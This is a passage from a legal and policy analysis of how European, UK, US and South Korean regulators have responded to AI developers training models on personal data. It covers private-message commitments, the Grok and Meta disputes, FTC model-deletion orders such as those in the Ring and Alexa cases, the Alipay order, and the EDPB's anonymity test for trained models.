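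The company could also try to inform Anna. Under the GDPR, a company that gets a person's data from another source normally has to tell that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) accepts that developers who collect text from the web may be able to use this exception. The exception is harder to justify for a mailbox, because every message includes its sender's address. But writing to all of Ben's correspondents would reveal that he uses the agent, and many of them would probably mistake the notice for spam.

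Ben's consent would not cover the people who have written to him. The company could limit training to messages that Ben wrote, but people often quote or discuss what others have told them. The DPC did not address a dataset in which every correspondent had agreed, presumably because it was judging the companies' actual plans. None of the companies is likely to have proposed getting everyone's consent, which would take a lot of work.

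The DPC was less strict about special category data. It told the companies they could not train on such data unless they fully complied with the GDPR, which would normally require explicit consent. Several companies committed not to use it, but the DPC's talks on this subject are continuing.

The promise about private messages may be easier to keep. A filter for sensitive remarks will miss some of them, but a developer can exclude private messages mainly by knowing where a text came from. An agent has to call a particular tool to open a mailbox, so the developer can log those calls and leave out every session that contains one.

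This method becomes less reliable if the agent stores what it has learned. It might note in a profile that Ben's sister is ill and mention this a month later while helping him plan a holiday. The later session would then contain Anna's information even though the agent had not reopened the mailbox.

### Unnamed companies and unpublished terms

The DPC did not name the companies, so people who use an agent cannot tell whether its developer has made the commitments, and journalists cannot check whether the developer keeps them. The DPC also did not publish the commitments' wording, start dates or duration.

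The wording matters because companies define private data differently. Google, for example, excludes the inbox from training but not summaries of the emails in it. The DPC described the abandoned plans as involving data that companies extract from message services through interactions with an agent. The natural reading of this description covers both Anna's email and a summary of it. A company might argue for a narrower reading, and nobody outside the talks can check whether the commitments rule that out.

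It is also unclear what happens if Ben copies Anna's message into a chatbot himself. The company may treat the text as part of an ordinary chatbot conversation because no agent extracted it, even though the effect on Anna is the same as if one had.

The commitments may apply only in the European Economic Area, because the DPC's authority over these companies comes from EU law. A company could keep its commitments and still train on the mail of users in other countries, including messages from people in Europe.

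The DPC published its view that this training breaks the GDPR as a statement on its website, not as a formal decision. A formal decision would contain findings and reasons, and the company could challenge it in court. A developer that took no part in the talks can still argue that its own plans pass the legitimate-interest test.

### How Ireland supervises AI companies

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has worked this way for years. One of its units supervises multinational technology companies and reviews their products before launch, separately from formal inquiries. In its September 2026 report on this work, the DPC calls the arrangement a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Companies take part voluntarily, and the DPC aims to influence a product's design before anyone's data go into it.

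Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services, according to its report summary, *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The total also covers facial recognition, age checks and systems that recommend content, so only some of the work concerned training on conversations.

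Generative AI accounted for about a fifth of the DPC's dealings with companies, according to figures that deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan gave at a conference in Dublin. AI as a whole made up 25% of those dealings, and generative AI made up 79% of that share (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

The report focuses on legitimate interest as a legal basis for training, which the DPC does not reject in principle. People can use their right to object in time only if they know about the training beforehand. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that 72% of the supervision unit's decisions involved transparency. Some companies had reasons for saying little. For example, the maker of a fraud detector might worry that criminals would learn how to evade it. But the DPC told companies that explaining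 themselves after they have used the data does not make up for missing information. It also criticised notices that are hard to find or appear in features people do not use.

This matters more for training than for most other uses of data, because a late objection usually affects only future models. In its December statement, the DPC reminded people of their right to opt out and encouraged them to read companies' policies. That advice is useful to Ben, but Anna would first have to find out which agents her correspondents use.

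A company that follows all the DPC's recommendations can still face an inquiry later, because the DPC does not treat a review as permission. In an article on the DPC's 2024 annual report, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran quotes the regulator as warning that early contact gives no company "carte blanche or advance approval".

The DPC also uses its formal powers. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, it imposed €530.77 million in fines in 2025 and has imposed €4.04 billion since May 2018. Nearly all of the 2025 total was one fine on TikTok for sending European users' data to China. For AI training, the DPC has mostly relied on talks, but it took X to court in 2024.

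### X's public posts and Grok

X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, let its sister company xAI train the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X shared users' data by default. Kelly and O'Shea, two lawyers writing in 2024, explain that X added an opt-out setting only later and relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Complainants argued that X's September 2023 privacy policy did not make clear how this basis applied to AI training.

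In August 2024, the DPC asked Ireland's High Court to intervene under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which allows the regulator to seek an urgent order suspending or prohibiting the use of data. The DPC had never before used this power as a lead authority. Within days, X undertook to stop using personal data from the public posts of users in the EU that it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September, X made the undertaking permanent, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

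The undertaking covered the data, but the DPC did not announce any requirement to withdraw or retrain any version of Grok already trained on the posts. xAI released Grok-2 less than a week after X first promised to stop, and outsiders could not tell whether xAI had used the disputed posts to train it.

In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. It does not appear to have announced a decision. If it finds that X broke the law, it will also have to consider what should happen to the model, which it did not have to do in 2024.

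### Meta's pause and the Cologne ruling

Meta planned to begin training in June 2024 on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe, and it too relied on legitimate interest. After the privacy organisation NOYB complained, the DPC held talks with Meta, which paused its plans. Kelly and O'Shea note that the DPC did not need to use section 134 this time. The DPC then asked the EDPB for an opinion on personal data in AI models, which the EDPB adopted in December 2024.

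Meta started the training in May 2025, after following several of the DPC's recommendations. It had made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, given people more time to object, and taken steps to remove identifying details from the data. It also agreed to report to the DPC on how well these measures worked. The training data included public posts and people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant, but Meta said it would not use private messages between friends and family.

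A German consumer association tried to stop Meta's training a few days before it began. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to grant an injunction. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training and had no equally effective alternative that used less personal data. The court considered that search engines could already find the posts, and that users could object or make their posts private. It also took into account that the DPC had reviewed the plans and had not moved to stop them. Because the application was urgent, the court examined the facts less thoroughly than it would in a full trial.

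Almost all of these reasons count against training on private messages. The exception is Meta's interest in better AI, which would be as strong as before. Search engines cannot find Anna's text to Ben, she cannot make it more private than it already is, and she cannot object to an agent she has never heard of. The DPC has reviewed plans of this kind and opposed them.

Sensitive data are also harder to excuse in a mailbox. The EDPB's draft guidelines recognise that a developer who collects web pages cannot always know in advance whether they contain such data. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, explains that the EDPB would sometimes exempt leftover sensitive data from the strict ban if four conditions are met:

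1. The use of the data resembles what a search engine does.
2. The developer did not intend to collect sensitive data.
3. It was genuinely difficult to know in advance that the material would contain any.
4. The developer takes measures to keep the data from spreading.

A company that trained on people's mailboxes would fail the third condition, since anyone would expect years of personal email to include medical appointments and family problems. The first would also be difficult to meet, because a search engine helps people find pages that are already public, while mailboxes are private. The company might meet the second and fourth, but the EDPB requires all the conditions to be met.

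The Cologne ruling concerned public posts, which their authors had chosen to show to strangers. It therefore gives little support to a company that wants to train on private messages, even though Meta's legal basis would be the same. Public posts can still be just as revealing as private ones, and many mention people who never agreed to appear.

### Ten developers in the United Kingdom

On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that ten developers of foundation models had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots and many other AI products. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) lists the developers as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

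The ICO chose eleven companies in 2025, based on their share of the UK market, the risk that they would break the rules, and whether they trained on higher-risk data. It paused its talks with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation of Grok, which is still under way. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this investigation also covers X and Grok's potential to create harmful sexualised images.

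The ten developers have committed to explaining more clearly how they use personal data, making it easier for people to exercise their rights, and assessing their safeguards more rigorously. Poireault reports that the ICO also expects every developer to identify a legal basis for training and to show that its safeguards materially reduce the risks.

Most of this was already required by law. The ICO's achievement was to apply these general duties to ten companies at once, but the public cannot see how much each one had to change. None of the changes it announced prohibits training on a particular kind of data. They could help Ben find an opt-out, but if he did not use it, Anna's message could still end up in a training set.

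The ICO acknowledges that the commitments leave some problems unsolved. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and that the ICO has raised this with the government. One difficulty, as Jameson points out, is that developers who collect data on a large scale are likely to take in special category data, and none of the law's exceptions fits model development well. The ICO also accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model remains an open problem, according to Heaton's *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026), a consultant's summary of press coverage.

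A regulator that raises a difficulty with the government may be preparing to enforce the law less strictly, or it may want ministers to write clearer rules. The ICO has said it will stay pragmatic and proportionate but will intervene against companies that go ahead without adequate safeguards. The ICO (2026) reported in January that its work had led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and that it had paused some uses of data until the companies could meet their legal obligations.

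### The launch of Muse

Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in November 2026, two months after TIME found that the agent profiles people who appear in its users' emails and chats. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), issued on 24 November, shows that the regulator had spoken to Meta before the launch and told it that both users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data.

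"The wider public" includes Anna, although the ICO did not explain how she could control anything. Meta might let non-users ask whether Muse holds a profile of them, but it would have to verify each person's identity and search the agents of people that person knows. The answer could also reveal that Ben uses Muse and what he has told it.

Meta agreed to join a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, through which the ICO will follow the technology and users' experience as the product develops. The ICO stressed that Meta remains responsible for complying with the law, and did not mention a promise to keep private messages out of training.

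The Irish DPC and the British ICO published their statements ten days apart. The ICO's statement named Meta but announced no limit on training. The DPC announced a limit without naming a company. Someone in Manchester who emails a Muse user therefore cannot tell from either statement whether Meta may train on the message.

### Promises compared with formal decisions

The regulators have used the word "commitment" for several different arrangements.

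| Companies | What they agreed to | What happens if they break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| X, Ireland, 2024 | Not to use certain public posts to train Grok | The High Court can punish X for contempt |
| Meta, Ireland, 2025 | Clearer notices, an easier objection form and a report on the safeguards | The DPC can open an inquiry or go to court |
| Several unnamed companies, Ireland, 2026 | Not to train on private messages | The DPC has threatened further regulatory action |
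| Ten developers, UK, 2026 | Clearer information, stronger rights procedures and tougher assessments | The ICO monitors progress and can intervene |
| Meta, UK, 2026 | Monitoring and reporting on Muse | The scheme is voluntary, but the ICO keeps its legal powers |

The best argument for commitments is that regulators can obtain them before training starts. South Korea's regulator fined Scatter Lab 14 months after the company began using private messages for Iruda. The Garante fined OpenAI almost two years after ChatGPT's launch, and fined Luka more than two years after blocking Replika. By then the companies had trained their models, and none of these decisions is known to have required them to remove what the models had learned. In the talks over AI agents, the DPC needed only weeks to obtain commitments, and if the companies keep them, there will be nothing to remove.

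Commitments also protect people who would never have complained. Anna cannot complain about an agent she does not know about, but a regulator that reads the developer's plans can object on her behalf. A company is also unlikely to go to court over something it has agreed to. Formal decisions are more likely to be overturned, as the ChatGPT fine was.

But the promises are weak in law, because the GDPR has no penalty for breaking a promise to a regulator. If one of the unnamed companies trained on private messages after all, the DPC would have to discover it, open a case and prove that the training itself was unlawful. The company would struggle to claim an innocent mistake, because the DPC has already told it that such training breaks the GDPR, and regulators must consider intent when they set a fine. Discovering the breach would be difficult, though, when only the company can see its training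 data and an agent may have learned from emails that it never quotes.

Commitments also create no precedent. Other developers can read a formal decision to learn why the regulator accepted one practice and rejected another. The Belgian decision, though incomplete, distinguishes ordinary from sensitive conversations and gives some reasons. A small developer can learn from the Irish statement that training on private messages is unlawful, but not whether summaries, de-identified excerpts or messages from consenting correspondents would be acceptable. A company that disagrees with the DPC also cannot go to court, because there is no decision to appeal.

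A company's promise is credible largely if the company expects the regulator to act when the promise is broken. Ireland's record is mixed. The DPC took X to court quickly in 2024, which probably made its later threats more believable. But the Grok inquiry has been open for almost 20 months without a published outcome, and companies have less reason to fear an inquiry if they expect it to take years.

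For private messages, the DPC was right to obtain promises first, because the companies could have finished training before a formal inquiry ended. This argument is weaker for the British commitments, because the ten developers had already trained models on large amounts of personal data. Better notices may influence what people share from now on, but they come too late to help people whose data are already in those models.

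The DPC could fix some of the weaknesses without starting over. It could name the companies and publish the exact wording of their commitments, so that users and researchers could look for breaches. It could also ask the companies to give the same undertaking to the High Court, as X did. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the European Commission can make a company's commitments legally binding and fine the company for breaking them. In August 2024, it made binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw a programme that rewarded people for watching videos. The GDPR has no equivalent procedure.

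## Orders to delete trained models in the United States and South Korea

The Irish commitments are meant to exclude private messages before a model is trained. Regulators can also order a company to delete a model after training. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did so in 2019, and South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, followed in January 2025. None of the models in these cases was a large language model, so it is uncertain how well such an order would work against one.

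### The aim of a deletion order and what it must define

If a regulator orders a company to delete only the messages it had no right to train on, the company keeps the model and any earnings from it. An order to delete the model takes away that gain too. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, as saying that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from "either the data or any algorithm developed using it".

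The FTC's legal power to demand the deletion of trained models is somewhat uncertain. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and Section 13(b) lets the FTC ask a court for an injunction against them. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* that Section 13(b) does not allow the FTC to recover a company's past profits. Lawyers call such recovery disgorgement. Americans call model deletion algorithmic disgorgement, so the ruling might appear to have ended that remedy too.

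*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that "algorithmic disgorgement" is a misleading name for these orders. Margot Kaminski explains the paper's reasoning in a review for the online law journal Jotwell: a deletion order governs a company's future conduct and involves no payment, so a court can still grant it as an injunction. Courts have had little chance to decide the question because the FTC has obtained its deletion orders through settlements.

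An order also has to define which models the company must destroy. The first such order, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from the consumer data at issue. Under this wording, the order covers a model trained on even one unlawful record. The regulator must also decide what to do about any models derived from the original, such as a newer version trained from its weights or another model trained on its replies.

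The deadline matters because the company can keep earning money from the model until then. Deletion is difficult to prove because a model's weights are computer files that an engineer can copy, and no inspector can establish that every copy is gone. Regulators therefore depend heavily on sworn statements, which at least expose the signer to prosecution for lying.

The FTC had also used the remedy against the photo app Everalbum, Weight Watchers and the education platform Edmodo before the Ring case of 2023. It later used the remedy against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the antivirus company Avast.

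### Children's voices and Alexa

In May 2023, after a referral from the FTC, the US government sued Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Alexa saved each request as an audio recording and a transcript. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, and by default Amazon kept their recordings forever.

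Amazon said it kept children's voice recordings to respond to their commands, let parents review them, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC replied that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping it indefinitely. The FTC did accept that the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, because they speak differently from adults.

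The FTC also alleged that Amazon misled people about deletion. Until mid-2019, Amazon erased only the audio when a parent deleted a child's recording. It kept the transcript and could go on using it to improve its products. The text disappeared from the parent's screen along with the play button, so the parent had no reason to suspect that Amazon still had it.

Amazon settled without admitting the allegations and paid a $25 million penalty, as the Justice Department announced. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023) requires Amazon to honour deletion requests. The company must also find child profiles unused for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep them or the child starts using Alexa again.

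After deleting the data, Amazon may not use them "for the creation or improvement of any Data Product", a term that includes models. But under the order, this ban "does not limit Defendant's use of any Data Product created prior to" the deletion, so Amazon could keep every speech model it had already trained on the children's voices. The cut-off is when Amazon processes each deletion, which can be long after the date of the order. If Amazon trains a model on a child's recording one day and deletes the recording the next, it can keep the model.

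The order's definition of "Voice Information" covers commands to the device, such as a request for the weather forecast, but excludes anything a user has sent to another person, such as a voice message to another Alexa user. Under the order, an adult can therefore require Amazon to delete the commands but not the messages. Children have more protection because the order separately covers any audio file that contains a child's voice.

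### Home videos and Ring

In the same week, the FTC announced its case against Ring, a home security camera company that Amazon has owned since 2018. The FTC alleged that Ring had let any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos, and that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in places like their bedrooms and bathrooms.

Ring had also used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. According to the FTC, the company took no adequate steps before January 2018 to tell customers that people were reviewing their videos for this purpose. It relied on a passage in its terms claiming a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development". Scatter Lab had relied on a similar phrase in its defence in South Korea.

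The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to destroy models as well as recordings. Ring had 30 days to destroy recordings from before March 2018 that its staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development. It had 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from that review and annotation, which the order calls "Affected Work Product". Ring also had to delete face embeddings, lists of numbers that software calculates from a picture of a face, and confirm all the deletions in a sworn statement.

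The order exempts work product that is "technically infeasible" to delete. To use the exemption, Ring's chief executive would have to identify the model and explain, under penalty of perjury, why it is infeasible to delete. Files can almost always be deleted, but an algorithm may be so closely built into other software that removing it breaks the product. The order does not define "technically infeasible", so Ring makes the initial decision about whether a model qualifies.

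Ring also had to destroy only the models that it had identified, or could reasonably identify, as coming from the old recordings. This limit is practical, since a company cannot delete a model it cannot identify. It may also favour companies with poor records, because they can more easily claim not to know which models are affected. A company that can trace each model back to its training data must delete every affected model it finds.

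Under the order, Ring may in future let people review a customer's video only with the express consent of an authorised user or for listed reasons such as a court order. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The order does not require consent from visitors whose conversations a camera picks up, only from people authorised to use the account.

### Why Amazon kept its models and Ring did not

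| | Alexa order | Ring order |
|---|---|---|
| Data to delete | Data that users or parents ask Amazon to delete, and data from inactive child profiles | Annotated recordings and face embeddings from before March 2018 |
| Existing models | Amazon may keep them | Ring must destroy them unless this is technically infeasible |
| Future use | Amazon may not train on data it has deleted | Ring generally needs express consent before people review videos |
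| Payment | $25 million penalty | $5.8 million for customer refunds |

The complaints suggest a reason for the difference. The FTC accused Ring of using videos for training without consent, so the training itself was part of the violation. Its main objection to Amazon was that the company kept recordings too long. If Amazon trained a model on a recording it was still entitled to keep, the model came from lawfully held data, even if Amazon later had to delete the recording.

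This works for some of the recordings but not for the transcripts. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept using transcripts to improve its products after parents asked it to delete the recordings. If Amazon improved any model with those transcripts, it benefited from data it should no longer have had, and on Slaughter's reasoning it should have lost that benefit.

In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2023) wrote that data used to improve algorithms "must be lawfully collected and lawfully retained". Slaughter and the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, joined the statement. The settlement enforces this requirement only for future models.

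Practical considerations may explain the rest of the difference between the orders. Ring's annotated videos were a limited collection with a clear end date. The deleted transcripts would have been scattered among the requests of millions of Alexa users, and destroying every speech model trained on them could have disabled a product with well over 100 million devices sold. Both orders were also settlements, so their terms partly reflect what the companies were willing to accept.

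### The FTC's change of direction

The FTC appears to have moved away from model deletion since Andrew Ferguson became its chair in January 2025. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. According to the law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), this was the first privacy case under Section 5 during Ferguson's time as chair.

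The facts of the OkCupid case resemble those of earlier deletion cases. In 2014 Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, asked OkCupid for data. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and OkCupid gave the company nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information. The FTC alleged that OkCupid did not restrict how Clarifai could use the data or tell users about the sharing, which its privacy policy ruled out. The FTC also accused the companies of trying to obstruct its investigation.

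The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data but does not require them to delete or pay anything. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 (PetaPixel, *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos*, 2026). Amazon had to pay a penalty in the Alexa case because it had also allegedly broken a children's privacy law that allows penalties.

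Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified this to the FTC on 7 April and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had also destroyed the models trained on them. Clarifai did not say how long it had used those models, but it had asked for the photos nearly 12 years earlier, so it had probably already had most of the benefit.

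The FTC had not sued Clarifai, and OkCupid could not delete another company's models. But in an earlier case, the FTC had required Rite Aid to instruct third parties that had received its data to delete any models they had trained on it. A similar clause would have been appropriate for OkCupid.

On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained open but that a remedy had to solve the problem (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Hughes and Whitford note that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either.

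In December 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin & Dana, the FTC also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote reviews and testimonials, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. The Rytr case was not based on unlawful training data, but the same reasoning would apply even more strongly to an order to destroy a model.

### South Korea and Alipay's risk model

The PIPC's January 2025 order involved payment records, not conversations, but it matters for cases like Iruda because it shows that the commission will order a company to destroy a model. The commission is not known to have given Scatter Lab such an order.

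Kakao Pay is a South Korean payment service accepted in Apple's App Store. Apple wanted to predict whether a customer would have enough money to pay. Alipay, which handled the connection between the two companies, built a model that gave each customer a "non-sufficient funds" score. Apple used the score to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases one at a time or together.

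PIPC (2025) describes two flows of data from Kakao Pay to Alipay. Three times between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent information about all of its users, about 16 million people, so that Alipay could build the model. The data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of payments and transfers each person had made in the past week. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent user data every day so that Alipay could calculate scores. Alipay also used this daily data, which covered about 40 million people in total, to update the model.

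Kakao Pay sent data on Android users as well as iPhone users, who made up less than a fifth of the total. None of these users had agreed to the transfer.

The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple just over 2.4 billion won, the latter for not telling users that Alipay was processing their data abroad. It did not fine Alipay, but ordered it to destroy the scoring model to "address the root cause" of the violations. Kakao Pay's fine came to about 148 won per person affected and Scatter Lab's to 172 won per user, both small amounts for the data involved.

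Kakao Pay challenged its sanctions and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026. The company had obtained consent to identify customers and settle their bills. The court held that this was not specific and clear consent to transfer the data or use them for the scores, according to Sung's *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (2026). The court also considered that Kakao Pay had sent data on people who did not use Apple's services.

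Kakao Pay's other main argument was that it had merely outsourced some work to Alipay. In South Korea, a company can give data to a contractor working on its behalf without asking customers for new consent, but it usually needs consent to give data to someone who will use it for their own purposes. Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the court found Alipay was working for Apple, which meant Kakao Pay had supplied its customers' data to a third party.

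Financial companies worry that courts could apply this reasoning to outside providers of fraud detection and other AI systems, particularly those that use the data to improve their own technology. Courts could also apply it to a company that sends its customers' chats to an outside AI developer and lets the developer train on them.

The court agreed that Kakao Pay had supplied the data unlawfully, which supports the basis of the deletion order. It did not decide whether destroying the model was proportionate, because the case was about the sanctions on Kakao Pay. In late June, the company's lawyers were reportedly considering an appeal.

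Neither the PIPC's announcement nor press coverage of the ruling indicates whether Alipay has destroyed the model. The announcement also gives no deadline and does not explain how Alipay must prove the deletion, whereas Ring had 90 days and had to provide a sworn statement. Verifying the deletion would be difficult anyway, because the order is addressed to a company in Singapore. *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) calls the order a rare example of a regulator enforcing privacy law against a model across borders.

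A few months later, in April 2025, the PIPC took a different approach to a general-purpose chatbot, ordering the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to stop unlawful transfers of user data and delete the data it had already sent abroad. IAPP's summary of the order does not include a requirement to destroy any model.

### When the unlawful data are a tiny share

Deletion suits a model like Alipay's because it had one purpose and, according to the PIPC, Alipay built it on data it should never have received. Destroying the model would deprive Apple of a way to predict failed payments, but the people whose data Alipay used would lose nothing they had asked for.

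Suppose a developer trains a general language model on 10 trillion word fragments, of which 2 billion, or 0.02%, come from conversations the developer had no right to use. An order that covers models developed "in whole or in part" from unlawful data would require the developer to destroy the entire model, including everything it had learned from the other 99.98%.

Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and considers it disproportionate for large language models, since such a small part of the data may contribute little to the model's value. He proposes that courts first ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If little of it does, they could still order deletion after considering how blameworthy the company was, the hardship the order would cause, and whether a narrower remedy such as filtering or unlearning would work.

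He is right that the wording of the early orders would produce extreme results for a large model. But a test based on share has a serious weakness if a court measures it by volume, because a developer could shrink the unlawful share just by adding more web pages. The companies that collect the most data would then be the safest. Volume can also understate the importance of conversations, because developers often use them in fine-tuning, where a small dataset can greatly change a model's behavior.

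Measuring value instead of volume avoids these problems but is hard. Kaminski objects that disputes over valuation could undo one of the main advantages of model deletion, that a regulator can order it without putting a price on anyone's loss of privacy. The most reliable way to measure value would be to train a second model without the conversations and compare the two. This would be very expensive, and a company that had done it would already own a lawful replacement.

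The order could also distinguish between stages of training. Developers usually save a model's weights after pretraining. If the unlawful conversations entered only during fine-tuning, a regulator could order the company to destroy the fine-tuned model and every version built from it, but let it keep the earlier weights. The company would have to repeat the fine-tuning with lawful data, which takes real work but much less than training a new model from scratch. If the conversations were already in the pretraining data, the company would have no version trained without them to return to.

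### Whether the threat deters companies

The best argument for model deletion is that other penalties are often too small. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024), a paper on synthetic training data, argues that the remedy changes a company's incentives because it risks losing a vital asset instead of paying a relatively small fine. This matters especially in the United States, where in 2021 the FTC lost its main way of recovering illegal profits, and where it often cannot fine first offenders. Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have promoted model deletion partly to replace those powers.

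The threat of model deletion deters companies only if they believe regulators will carry it out. The FTC let Amazon keep Alexa's models even when the agency's leaders were enthusiastic about the remedy, and its current leaders regard the remedy as extreme. A developer with a model worth billions of dollars could reasonably conclude that no regulator will make it destroy the whole model. A narrower order that regulators use regularly might deter the developer more.

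Delay further weakens the threat of deletion. The PIPC ordered Alipay to destroy its model almost seven years after Kakao Pay first sent the data. Developers replace language models far more quickly, so a company might retire the original model before a regulator orders its deletion. To have any effect, the order would then have to cover the successors that inherited its weights, and deleting each successor would destroy more lawful work.

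Destroying a widely used model can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Christina Lee, in an article that Kaminski reviews, points out that many companies build their products on another company's general model. If the developer has to delete that model, a hospital or school could lose a product that depends on it. The company responsible may also be one other than the developer, such as OkCupid, which gave Clarifai the photos.

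Lee compares some deletion orders to product recalls, where a regulator can start with a warning or a minor repair and stop sales only if the danger is serious enough. This approach works best when the model itself is harming people, for example by revealing private messages in its replies. It works less well when a company took messages unlawfully but its model does no visible harm, because a repair would let the company keep most of what it gained.

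Neither approach works well once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can delete its own copy and stop distributing the model, but it cannot erase the copies on other people's computers. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody yet knows how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model it was later told to destroy. If the FTC were lenient because the damage was irreversible, companies with doubtful training data would have a reason to publish their models early.

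## The European opinion on models trained unlawfully

European regulators can also order a company to erase a trained model, though none of the Italian, Belgian or Irish cases against chatbot makers is known to have ended that way. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addressed unlawful training in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024. Under the opinion, the consequences depend largely on whether anyone can still get personal data out of the finished model.

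Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for the opinion because the national regulators had no common position on AI models. The EDPB addressed the opinion to those regulators, who must take "utmost account" of it. In a presentation on the opinion, the EDPB secretariat (2025) noted that the Board could follow up with a binding decision in a specific case.

The opinion analyses the effects of unlawful training only for companies that had no valid legal basis, and not for other violations such as failing to inform people properly. It also omits the rules on special category data and on using data for a new purpose, which raise two of the main problems with training on private conversations. A regulator with a case like the Belgian one, where the company lacked explicit consent for sensitive messages, therefore has to work out part of the answer itself.

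### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about the people in the training data. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice.

A general chatbot has no such purpose, but its weights may still have absorbed personal data. The EDPB therefore set a test with two parts. The likelihood must be insignificant that someone using reasonable means could:

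1. extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, with little or no use of its normal interface;
2. obtain such data by querying the model, either deliberately or by accident.

Both parts must be true for every person whose data the company used. Suppose a company trains a model on messages from 50,000 people, and testers recover messages from five of them. Those five are only 0.01% of the people, but the model fails the test because the likelihood is not insignificant for them.

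"Reasonable means" covers everything the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to try. A regulator has to consider the cost and time required, the technology available, and any extra information that would help identify someone. It also has to consider people who were never supposed to have access, such as someone who steals the weights. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one anybody can download.

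A filter that blocks personal data in a chatbot's replies helps with the second part of the test but does little for the first, because someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

### The evidence a developer should keep

The EDPB expects regulators to assume by default that a model needs a thorough evaluation. A company that claims its model is anonymous should ideally have records of:

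- how it chose its data sources, and which ones it excluded;
- how it reduced the personal data before training, and why it did not use anonymous or pseudonymised data if it decided against them;
- any training methods that limit what the model retains about individuals, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data can affect the result much;
- its data protection impact assessment, or its reasons for not doing one, and any advice from its data protection officer;
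- which attacks it expected, and how it protected the model against them;
- who tested the model, when and how, and what they found;
- the amount of training data compared with the number of weights;
- what it told the people affected and the companies deploying the model about the remaining risks.

The tests should include attempts to make the model repeat its training data and to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Passing a test proves only that the model resists that kind of attack. No item on the list is decisive by itself.

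If the regulator cannot confirm that the company took effective measures, it can find a breach of accountability, the principle that the Garante applied to OpenAI. A company with poor records could therefore be found in breach even if nobody can extract anything from its model. The Ring order may instead have given companies an incentive to keep poor records.

### Three situations after unlawful training

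The EDPB distinguishes three situations, according to whether the model still contains personal data and who uses it.

| Situation | Effect on later use | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
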